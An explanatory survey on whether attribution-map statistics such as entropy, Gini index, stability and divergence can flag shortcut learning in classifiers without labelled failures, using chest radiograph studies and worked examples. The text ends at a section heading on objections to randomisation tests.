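# Can attribution statistics flag shortcut learning without labelled test failures?

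## Shortcuts, attribution maps and the problem of missing failure labels

Shortcut learning is a common failure in machine learning in which a model solves its training task with a cue that will not work where people want to use the model. Researchers can look for such cues with an attribution map, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. They also compute attribution statistics from these maps, such as how concentrated the scores are or how much they change from one training run to the next. It is an open question whether these statistics can flag shortcut learning before anyone has collected and labelled the model's failures.

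Chest radiographs provide a well-documented case of shortcut learning. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on radiographs from Indiana. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level.) Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the joint test set.

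The team also trained a second network to identify the hospital. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Because these heatmaps come from the hospital network, they show that the token was available as a shortcut, but not whether the pneumonia network used it. Resampling gave better evidence that the pneumonia network relied on differences between hospitals. The team built cohorts of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both, AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

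*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) directly tested whether a model relied on the left/right markers in radiographs, by swapping them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and by more than random patches of the same size could explain.

### What counts as a shortcut

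A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a cue, such as the token in the corner, that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model should work. A core feature, such as the shadow on the lung, stays predictive when conditions change. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, such as data from a new hospital.

The definition of a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which are used to treat a collapsed lung and therefore often appear in radiographs of the condition. A network that detects the tube might do well at many hospitals but still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who have no tube yet.

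Models can pick up shortcuts even when the core feature predicts the label well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In their synthetic data, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. When they made the shortcut's signal 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would.

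Ordinary test accuracy misses shortcuts because the test examples come from the same pool as the training examples. A shortcut that predicts the label in training also predicts it in testing, so a model that uses it scores well. In the breast MRI dataset *SpurBreast* (2025), when the scanner's magnetic field strength tracked the diagnosis, validation accuracy reached about 100% within the first few epochs, while accuracy on a test set without that link stayed around 50%. Other planted links, with ethnicity or menopausal status, did much less harm, and test accuracy stayed above 70%.

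The pneumonia network's AUROC was 0.931 on pooled data from Mount Sinai and NIH, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on NIH alone. Scoring each hospital separately would have revealed a problem immediately, but this requires knowing to split the data by hospital. Zech and colleagues noticed only on manual review that Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different makers, which produced visibly different images. Annotations of this sort, which mark where a model fails or which inputs contain a shortcut, are failure labels, and they are usually missing.

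### How attribution maps work

Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for the class being examined, and let $x_i$ be one part of the input, such as a pixel or a word. The main families of attribution methods differ in how they use $f$ to compute a score for each $x_i$.

Input gradients are the simplest attribution method. They score each input $x_i$ by $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. However, when a model is very confident, its output may barely respond to small input changes, so even a decisive cue can have a gradient near zero.

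Integrated Gradients gets round this by moving in $m$ steps from a blank baseline $x'$ (a black image, or all-zero word vectors) to the real input, and averaging the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With enough steps the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so the map divides up the whole change in output.

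Grad-CAM works on a late layer of an image network, where each feature map $A^k$ shows where a learned pattern appears. It weights each map by $\alpha_k$, the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over the map's positions. It then adds the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values: $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The resulting heatmap is coarse because the layer has low resolution. In the pneumonia study, the last convolutional layer was a 7 × 7 grid. The heatmaps of the metal token came from an older relative of Grad-CAM that uses the classifier's own weights instead of gradients.

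Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back one layer at a time. A unit $j$ with activation $a_j$ receives a share of the relevance $R_k$ of each unit $k$ above it, in proportion to what it contributed through the weight $w_{jk}$:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Practical versions adjust the denominator so that it cannot come close to zero.

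Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. They hide parts of the input and watch the output. Leave-one-out removes a single word and records the drop in probability. The method from *RISE* (2018) multiplies an image by thousands of random masks $M$ and scores each pixel by

$$a_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x\odot M)\,M_i]}{\mathbb{E}\,[M_i]}$$

which, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, is roughly the model's average output over the masks that keep pixel $i$.

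Leave-one-out attribution, which removes one feature at a time, can score both a shortcut and a core feature low because the two are redundant in the training data. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example with two redundant cues, where removing one reduces the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

None of these methods distinguishes legitimate features of the input from shortcuts. A map that peaks on a metal token has much the same shape as one that peaks on a small nodule, and only someone who knows radiographs can tell them apart. Attribution statistics are meant to detect shortcuts without that expert's judgement.

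### Reliance, calibration and accuracy under shift

Relying on a shortcut, having poorly calibrated confidence and losing accuracy when the data change are different problems, though people often conflate them. A warning sign of one is not necessarily a warning sign of the others.

Calibration needs a definition first. Of 100 predictions that a well-calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8, about 80 turn out right. To measure the departure from this, researchers sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error:

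$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Poor calibration does not require a shift. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a 110-layer image classifier with an old five-layer one on a standard set of photographs. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They did not look for shortcuts, so the network may have used some. However, their fix, temperature scaling, only divides the model's raw class scores by a single constant, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged. It can turn a bad ECE into a good one while the network uses the same cues and gives the same answers.

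A model can also be well calibrated while relying heavily on shortcuts. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five language models on eight text-classification tasks. For each prediction, they took the three tokens with the highest Integrated Gradients scores and checked whether these were among the 5% of tokens most strongly tied to the predicted label in the dataset. If so, they counted the prediction as shortcut-cued. On a news-topic task, all five models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, yet 92% to 97% of their predictions were shortcut-cued.

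That count is too high because it treats "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut, when most people would call it a good reason to label the review positive. Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the link seems weaker in their results across tasks. On hate-speech detection, the shortcut rate was again above 90%, but ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. It is safer to conclude only that a low ECE doesn't rule out shortcuts.

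A model can rely on a shortcut without losing accuracy under a particular shift. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both the training dataset and the external one. If more men than women have the disease in both datasets, guessing from sex also raises the model's score on the external test.

Accuracy can fall without any shortcut, too. DeGrave and colleagues considered this explanation for their own results. Many of their COVID-positive training images came from figures in scientific publications, which probably favour visibly diseased lungs, while the outside hospitals labelled patients by laboratory test. A network that read lungs perfectly would still miss a patient whose test was positive and whose lungs looked normal. (They relabelled the outside images by what radiologists saw, the gap remained, and so they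 ruled this explanation out for their case.)

Sometimes all three do occur together. Delaunay audited seven small language models that return probabilities over fixed options instead of text. The most accurate model on an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another scored 96%, but it was also one of two that got only 16% to 21% of trap questions right. In these questions, the second sentence is a clause copied from the first. For example, "If it rains, the match will stop" does not imply "It rains". The two models' ECE rose to about 0.18 on the trap dataset.

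### How much labelling goes into a "label-free" score

Many methods that look unsupervised have used labels somewhere. It helps to distinguish four degrees.

1. No labels. The builder has the model, some unlabelled inputs and the maps.
2. Ordinary task labels, the kind that the model needed for training anyway. The flag of Bihani and Rayz belongs here: it needs to know which words go with which label, but nobody marked any word as a shortcut.
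3. A trusted reference. This may be a second model that someone believes to be free of the shortcut, or a population of inputs on which someone believes the model works. If the reference shares the shortcut, nothing will stand out against it.
4. Labelled failures, from which the builder sets the score's weights, direction or threshold.

A warning is label-free if its formula, direction and threshold are all chosen without using labelled failures. Otherwise, it is a fitted score. Researchers still need to check a label-free warning against labelled failures afterwards. But if they compute twenty statistics and pick the one that separates the bad models from the good ones, they have used the labels to choose it and should not present it as label-free.

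Direction, meaning whether concentrated or diffuse maps count as the warning sign, is the easiest of these to overlook. Highly concentrated maps could mean that a model is relying on a tag or that it has found a small lesion. In the pneumonia study, the hospital signal was both localized and widespread. The metal token was a bright spot in one corner, but on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH radiograph were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network using that signal could produce a concentrated map or a diffuse one. Someone has to choose the direction, and people often do so by looking at known failures.

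### One prediction or a whole model

Some warnings concern a single prediction, such as a radiograph that a human should review, and others concern a whole model, such as a network that should not be deployed. To flag single predictions, a score only has to rank likely errors above likely successes. Delaunay evaluates confidence scores this way, because a system that abstains on its least confident inputs only needs to rank inputs by confidence.

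Success at flagging individual predictions is weak evidence of success at flagging whole models, and vice versa. If every radiograph carries the token and the network always uses it, all the attribution maps look alike. A score that compares predictions with one another then cannot detect the shortcut, even though the whole model is compromised. Evidence about whole models is also scarcer, because each trained model is one data point, while a test set provides thousands of predictions.

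Pooling data can also make a score that flags errors in single predictions look better than it is. When researchers mix familiar and shifted inputs, the score may only reflect which batch an input came from. Similarly, the pneumonia network ranked patients much better across the two hospitals combined than within either, in large part because it could tell the hospitals apart.

### Out-of-distribution tests as a yardstick

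Researchers usually check whether a warning was right with a labelled out-of-distribution test, which uses the same task on data from another source. This works only if the shortcut fails in the new data, and it often doesn't. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift can reveal shortcut reliance, then audited the leading benchmarks and found that most appeared not to meet them.

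In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured how much question-answering models rely on shortcuts when picking out an answer from a passage. They tested ten models trained on a dataset called SQuAD, five of them among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They looked at five shortcuts documented in earlier work, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, or answering a "who" question with the first person named in the passage. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured a model's reliance as the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

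They then ranked the models by average reliance, ranked them again by accuracy on each outside dataset, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained a fresh model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average reliance of a model trained on it |
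|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (ordinary validation) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

(The paper also prints 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, which leaves the order as it is.)

Two of the five outside datasets did far worse than SQuAD's ordinary validation set at revealing shortcuts. Even when τ is decent, the top-ranked model can be a bad choice, because picking the best model by its results on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean a 23% larger average dependence on shortcuts. The last column shows that models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the SQuAD model did, so those datasets contain the same shortcuts. This can only partly explain the poor results, because TriviaQA also revealed shortcuts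 best. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that odd formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions outweighs every other factor.

With ten models, a few swaps in the ranking change τ considerably, and a model could rely on a sixth, undocumented shortcut. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that accuracy on one outside dataset is a good measure of shortcut reliance.

Averages over an outside dataset can also hide failures caused by shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of standard benchmarks, some covering more than half of the outside data, where models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Benchmarks built around shortcuts can also rank the same methods differently. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared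 published results for 22 methods of reducing shortcut reliance, and the best method on one popular image benchmark was the second worst on another.

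## How concentration, stability and unusualness are measured

An attribution statistic reduces one or more attribution maps to a single number. Researchers first used several of the common statistics to grade explanations, and later to judge models. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) counted attribution spread over many features as a fault in the explanation because they wanted maps that people can easily understand. A warning system is meant to detect faults in the model, and a statistic that suits one of these purposes may not suit the other.

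### Concentration

Take a map with $n$ cells, which may be pixels, patches or words, and let $a_i$ be the score of cell $i$. Dividing each absolute score by the total gives shares that add up to one:

$$p_i=\frac{|a_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}|a_j|}$$

Attribution entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when one cell holds all the importance and $\ln n$ when all $n$ cells hold equal shares. The quantity $e^H$ is easier to picture because it is the number of equally important cells that would give the same entropy. Bhatt and colleagues use the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the measure to text.

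The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the shares from the smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to the largest, $p_{(n)}$. Then

$$G=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{2k-n-1}{n}\,p_{(k)}$$

which is 0 when all cells hold the same share and $1-1/n$ when one cell holds everything. As a map becomes more concentrated, entropy falls and the Gini index rises. If a map has only two levels, high and low, the formula reduces to the share held by the high cells minus the fraction of cells that are high.

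Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures of concentration against six requirements, and only the Gini index met them all. One requirement is that moving part of a large score to a smaller one must lower the measure. Another is that adding a copy of the whole set must leave the measure unchanged. Entropy as defined above fails this requirement, because each doubling of the set adds $\ln 2$.

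Neither formula uses the positions of the cells. Spatial variance does. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the position of cell $i$ and $\bar{\mathbf{r}}=\sum_i p_i\mathbf{r}_i$ is the map's centre of mass, then

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,\lVert\mathbf{r}_i-\bar{\mathbf{r}}\rVert^2$$

This is small when the attribution sits in one spot, and large when it covers a wide area or sits in several distant spots.

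### Three maps with 100 cells

Suppose we divide a chest radiograph into a 10 × 10 grid of cells. Map A has 90% of its attribution on four cells that cover a hospital tag, with the rest spread evenly over the other 96. Map B has the same distribution, but its four cells cover a lesion. Map C has 90% on 60 background cells and the rest on the other 40.

In map A, each tag cell holds a share of 0.225 and each other cell about 0.00104, so

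$$H_A=-0.9\ln 0.225-0.1\ln 0.00104\approx 1.34+0.69=2.03$$

$$G_A=0.90-0.04=0.86$$

| Map | Where 90% of the attribution falls | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of cells | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cells on a hospital tag | 2.03 | 8 | 0.86 |
| B | 4 cells on a lesion | 2.03 | 8 | 0.86 |
| C | 60 background cells | 4.38 | 80 | 0.30 |
| Flat map, for comparison | Evenly everywhere | 4.61 | 100 | 0 |

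Maps A and B get identical values, although one model relies on a shortcut and the other on the disease.

This holds for any two maps that have the same cell values in different positions. Entropy adds up a quantity for each cell, and the Gini index sorts the cells first, so shuffling them changes neither. Hurley and Rickard make this a precondition for any measure of sparsity, ahead of their six requirements. A rule based only on entropy and the Gini index must therefore classify A and B the same way. Neither a better threshold nor a classifier trained on labelled failures could separate them using these two numbers, which are identical for both maps.

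Entropy can still be useful in a collection of images where the shortcuts are usually larger than the core features, or usually smaller, because it will then correlate with shortcut reliance. But someone has to know which is true of the collection beforehand or learn it from labelled failures.

Taking the positions of cells into account helps only a little. If the tag in map A is a 2 × 2 block in one corner, the spatial variance is 5.2 squared cell widths. Moving the tag's four cells to the four corners of the image raises the variance to 38. Spatial variance can therefore distinguish one compact spot from several distant ones, but it can't distinguish the tag from a compact lesion in the opposite corner, which would also score 5.2.

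### Stability under small changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in a map when the input moves by at most $r$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the map for input $x$, then

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x,r)=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\rVert$$

Researchers can't try every possible change, so they draw some at random. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) used ten per image, with a radius of 0.2. With thousands of pixel values to vary, ten draws will usually miss the worst case, so the result is a lower bound on the true maximum. Bhatt and colleagues instead compare $x$ with nearby real data points that get the same prediction, and they also define an average version of the measure.

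Researchers can also measure stability under changes to the model. They add noise to the weights or retrain from another random start, then measure how much the attribution map changes for the same input.

A map can be stable because it ignores the input. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant map is the most stable explanation possible. Averaging the maps of several noisy copies of an input, a technique called SmoothGrad, also lowers sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues found that in most cases moderate smoothing both lowered sensitivity and improved fidelity, meaning how well the scores predict the change in output when the input changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that smoothing involves a trade-off between describing the model at exactly $x$ and describing its average behaviour around $x$.

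### Similarity between two maps

Researchers compare attribution maps to check whether two inputs, models or training runs lead to the same attribution. Spearman's rank correlation compares two maps by replacing each score with its rank and correlating the ranks. It is 1 when the scores are in the same order in both maps, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

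Top-$k$ overlap looks only at the highest-scoring cells. If $T_k(a)$ is the set of cells in the top $k$ percent of map $a$, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_k(a,b)=\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{|T_k(a)\cup T_k(b)|}$$

Structural similarity (SSIM) is a measure from image processing. It slides a small window over both maps and compares their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ inside it:

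$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero.

Cells that are zero in both maps inflate rank correlation. *A Note about* (2018) illustrates this with pairs of random positive vectors of 784 numbers, the size of a small digit image. When half of the positions were zero in both vectors, the correlation was above 0.8, even though the remaining numbers were unrelated. Radiographs often have black borders, which could inflate the correlation in the same way because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives them a score of exactly zero.

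Overlap depends on $k$ even for unrelated maps. Two random maps have an expected overlap of about 0.005 in the top 1% of cells and 0.11 in the top 20%. For text, *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) takes the top half of the words in each map and divides the number of shared words by half the sentence length, so unrelated maps score about 0.5. The paper also sets negative rank correlations to zero, which raises the average.

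A low SSIM score may only mean that a map is noisy. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that random, uncorrelated maps minimise the expected absolute value of SSIM, so a low score does not show that two models use different features.

Maps A and B share none of their top four cells and have a rank correlation of −0.04, so similarity measures can tell them apart, which entropy cannot. But the comparison is symmetric, so it does not show which map is on the shortcut.

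### Distance from a reference population

An unusual map is one that lies far from a set of reference maps. A simple way to measure this is to average the shares of the reference maps into one map $q$, then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $q$ and the new map $p$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

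It runs from 0 for identical maps to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ for maps that share no cells.

If all the reference maps look like map B, map A scores 0.60 and the tag stands out. But if the reference maps come from a hospital that tags every film, and the model always uses the tag, they look like map A. Map B then scores 0.60, although it belongs to the only sound prediction.

A further difficulty is that lesions appear in different places in different patients, while a tag stays in its corner. If a model correctly relies on lesions, its maps differ cell by cell and each lies far from their average, whereas the maps of a model that relies on the tag all lie close to theirs. Comparing the maps' entropies instead of their cells removes this difficulty, but then maps A and B look the same again.

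### Choices that change the value

Entropy depends strongly on resolution. Splitting each cell of map A into four equal parts leaves the picture and the Gini index unchanged but raises entropy from 2.03 to 3.42. Dividing by the maximum, $\ln n$, is a common remedy, but it only partly corrects for this. Map A's normalised entropy still rises from 0.44 with 100 cells to 0.57 with 400 and 0.76 at 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks.

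Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, when they decoded brain scans into the internal representations of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and of CLIP variants trained on inputs altered to fool the network (adversarial training). At full resolution, average normalised entropy was between 0.986 and 0.991 for every model, so it barely distinguished them. When the team merged neighbouring pixels into coarser cells, entropy fell for the adversarially trained variants but stayed fairly level for ordinary CLIP.

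Merging cells also makes entropy depend on position. Adding up the shares in each 2 × 2 block of the grid lowers map A's entropy to 0.64 if the tag fills one block, but only to 1.83 if the tag's four cells are in the grid's four corners. A compact tag and a compact lesion that line up with the blocks still have the same entropy.

Discarding the signs of attribution scores can reverse a finding. Entropy is defined only for non-negative numbers, so researchers usually take absolute values, which counts evidence against a class the same as evidence for it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and compared the attribution maps before and after. When they used absolute values, the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients stayed high, as though the map hardly depended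 on what the network had learned. When they kept the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

A statistic computed on an average map can differ from the average of that statistic over the individual maps. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two maps with two features each, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Both have an entropy of 0, but their mean, $(-0.5,0.5)$, has the highest entropy possible for two features. Similarly, a model that relies on lesions could have a concentrated map for every patient but a diffuse average map.

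A map also explains one output, usually the class with the highest score, as in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). If a small input change gives another class the highest score, the map may change sharply only because it now explains that class. This is a good reason to compare only inputs with the same prediction, as Bhatt and colleagues do.

The attribution method can affect these statistics more than the model does. Bykov and colleagues tested several methods on digits pasted onto random photographs. Plain gradients gave a Gini index of 0.63 and a max-sensitivity of 0.076, and SmoothGrad gave 0.53 and 0.059. A method that averages over both noisy inputs and noisy weights gave 0.57 and 0.015, a fivefold drop in sensitivity from plain gradients without retraining.

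For comparison, *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarial training raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps by 0.06 to 0.08 on three image datasets. Switching from plain gradients to SmoothGrad changed the Gini index by more than that, though the comparison is rough because the datasets and methods differ.

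The Gini index also depends on the input. Digit images are mostly black, so even an ordinarily trained network can have a high Gini index on them. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report the difference from such a network instead of the raw value.

Researchers can check whether such choices drive a result. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) reports that attribution becomes modestly more concentrated during a driving event. The paper recomputes the change with small scores removed at several thresholds and with two ways of binning the data, and entropy still falls.

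### What could tell the tag from the lesion

Distinguishing map A from map B requires information that entropy and the Gini index don't contain. This could be an assumption about location, such as that nothing in the outer border of a radiograph is diagnostic, or a mask that marks the object or lesion. Bykov and colleagues use relevance rank accuracy, which is the fraction of the map's $K$ highest-scoring cells that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of cells in the mask. With a mask of the lesion, map B scores 1 and map A scores 0.

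A mask doesn't require failure labels, but using one means treating everything inside it as a core feature and everything outside it as a shortcut. This is wrong for the chest tubes that Zech and colleagues describe, which lie over the lung. It can also be wrong for the background. Bok and colleagues saw ordinary CLIP give weight to the background in some images, but they declined to call this a shortcut because people also use context.

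Bykov and colleagues report scores only for their synthetic digits, where the background has no link to the label. On natural photographs, a low score could mean that the map is wrong, or that it correctly shows a model using the background.

A model's attributions can also be compared with those of a trusted reference model. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into regions and ranks the regions by average attribution. It then compares the rankings of three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute of the patient or image. The method needs labels for that attribute, so someone must already suspect which attribute the shortcut follows.

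The most direct evidence comes from changing a region of an image and seeing how the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on radiographs. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) corrupts image regions for 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature. In one image of a monitor, corrupting the keyboard on the desk improved the prediction. An intervention shows that the model responds to the region, but people still have to decide whether the feature is a shortcut. For *Spuriosity Rankings*, people had annotated the pairs beforehand.

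### Whether dispersed or concentrated attribution is the warning sign

Without such information, researchers have to decide whether dispersed or concentrated attribution is the bad sign, and published work disagrees. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats dispersed attribution as the bad sign, on the grounds that a network using background, texture or colour will have a more spread-out attribution map than one that follows an object's contours. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, treat concentrated attribution as the bad sign in self-driving systems, because a plan that depends on one small region could fail if something blocks or disturbs that region.

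On the three maps, the dispersion rule flags C and misses A. The concentration rule flags A, but it also flags B and misses C.

Dispersion is a reasonable warning sign when the core feature is compact and the likely shortcuts are large, such as the scenery behind a single photographed object or a scanner signature that covers a whole radiograph. The rule fails if the shortcut is small, such as a tag, a watermark or a single word, or if the core feature is itself widespread, like a disease that affects both lungs.

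Chalasani and colleagues provide some theoretical support for preferring concentrated maps. They show that, in single-layer networks, adversarial training does more than ordinary training to shrink the weights of features that are only weakly associated with the label, so the resulting maps are more concentrated.

However, the theorem measures a feature's strength by its association with the label in the training data, so a tag that almost determines the label counts as strong. Adversarial training could therefore remove the weaker cues and leave the shortcut, which would produce a map much like A.

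Concentration is a sensible warning sign when the known shortcuts are small, or when a good decision needs several pieces of evidence. A driver has to watch the road ahead, the neighbouring lanes and the traffic lights, so a driving plan that rests on a single patch of one image is suspicious. When a model searches for small lesions, however, a correct map should be concentrated. The rule also mainly addresses fragility. A model with map B would fail if something covered the lesion, even though it uses the right feature.

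### Stable maps from a model that uses a shortcut

It is also unclear whether high or low stability should indicate a shortcut. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) suggests that training a model to have stable attribution maps may help remove shortcuts, because intuitively a shortcut should not attract attribution reliably. The paper calls this plausible but does not claim to have shown it, and it notes that stable attribution need not be correct.

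The intuition can fail even for a linear model. Let $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the brightness of the tag and $x_2$ is the brightness of the lesion. The gradient map is $(w_1,w_2)$ for every input, so max-sensitivity is 0 whatever the weights are. A model with weights $(1,0)$ does not use the lesion, yet its maps are just as stable as those of a model with weights $(0,1)$.

A tag of fixed shape in a fixed place is an easy cue for deep networks to use consistently, even though they are not linear. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a real case like map A, in which networks had learned to link a tag to the label "pre-puberty". There is no reason to expect a little noise in the image to move the attribution away from such a tag.

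Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for single-layer networks with common loss functions, penalizing unstable Integrated Gradients maps is equivalent to adversarial training. Such a penalty would then leave a strong shortcut in place, for the reason given above.

Unstable maps are a plausible warning when the shortcut is a faint pattern that small changes can disrupt, or when several redundant cues predict the label and models from different training runs rely on different ones. Even then, a researcher first has to rule out a noisy attribution method as the cause of the instability.

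Stable attribution maps can be a warning sign when they are compared across patients rather than across slightly altered copies of one image. Lesions appear in different places, so a model whose maps always peak in the same corner deserves a closer look.

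## Whether attribution maps reflect what the model uses: proofs and sanity checks

A statistic computed from attribution maps inherits their faults. If a method mostly traces the edges in an image, the entropy of its maps measures how spread out those edges are. That entropy would be about the same for a model that relies on the lesion, a model that relies on the tag and a model that has learned nothing. Whether to treat concentrated or dispersed maps as the warning sign matters only if the maps depend on the model.

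### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests of this dependence. The first is the weight test described earlier, in which they replaced learned weights with random ones from the top layer down until none remained, comparing the map with the original at each step. In a variant of this test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and they randomised it in 17 steps. The others were small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

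In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Because these labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise them, and its accuracy on new images stays at chance. They then compared this network's attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its hybrid with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation works like plain gradients, except that it sets negative values to zero as they pass back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner. Its maps hardly changed as the network lost its learned weights. On a digit network trained with shuffled labels, the method still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

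The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. Its map of a bird still looked like a bird after several blocks of the network were randomized. One reason is that the method multiplies gradients by the input, so black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the product, especially for digits on a black background.

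Convolution can also produce edges by itself. Take a network with one 3 × 3 filter $w$ that adds up the filter's positive responses over the whole image $x$:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\max\big(0,(w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel respond positively. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes near an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if $w$ is random.

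### Objections to the randomisation tests

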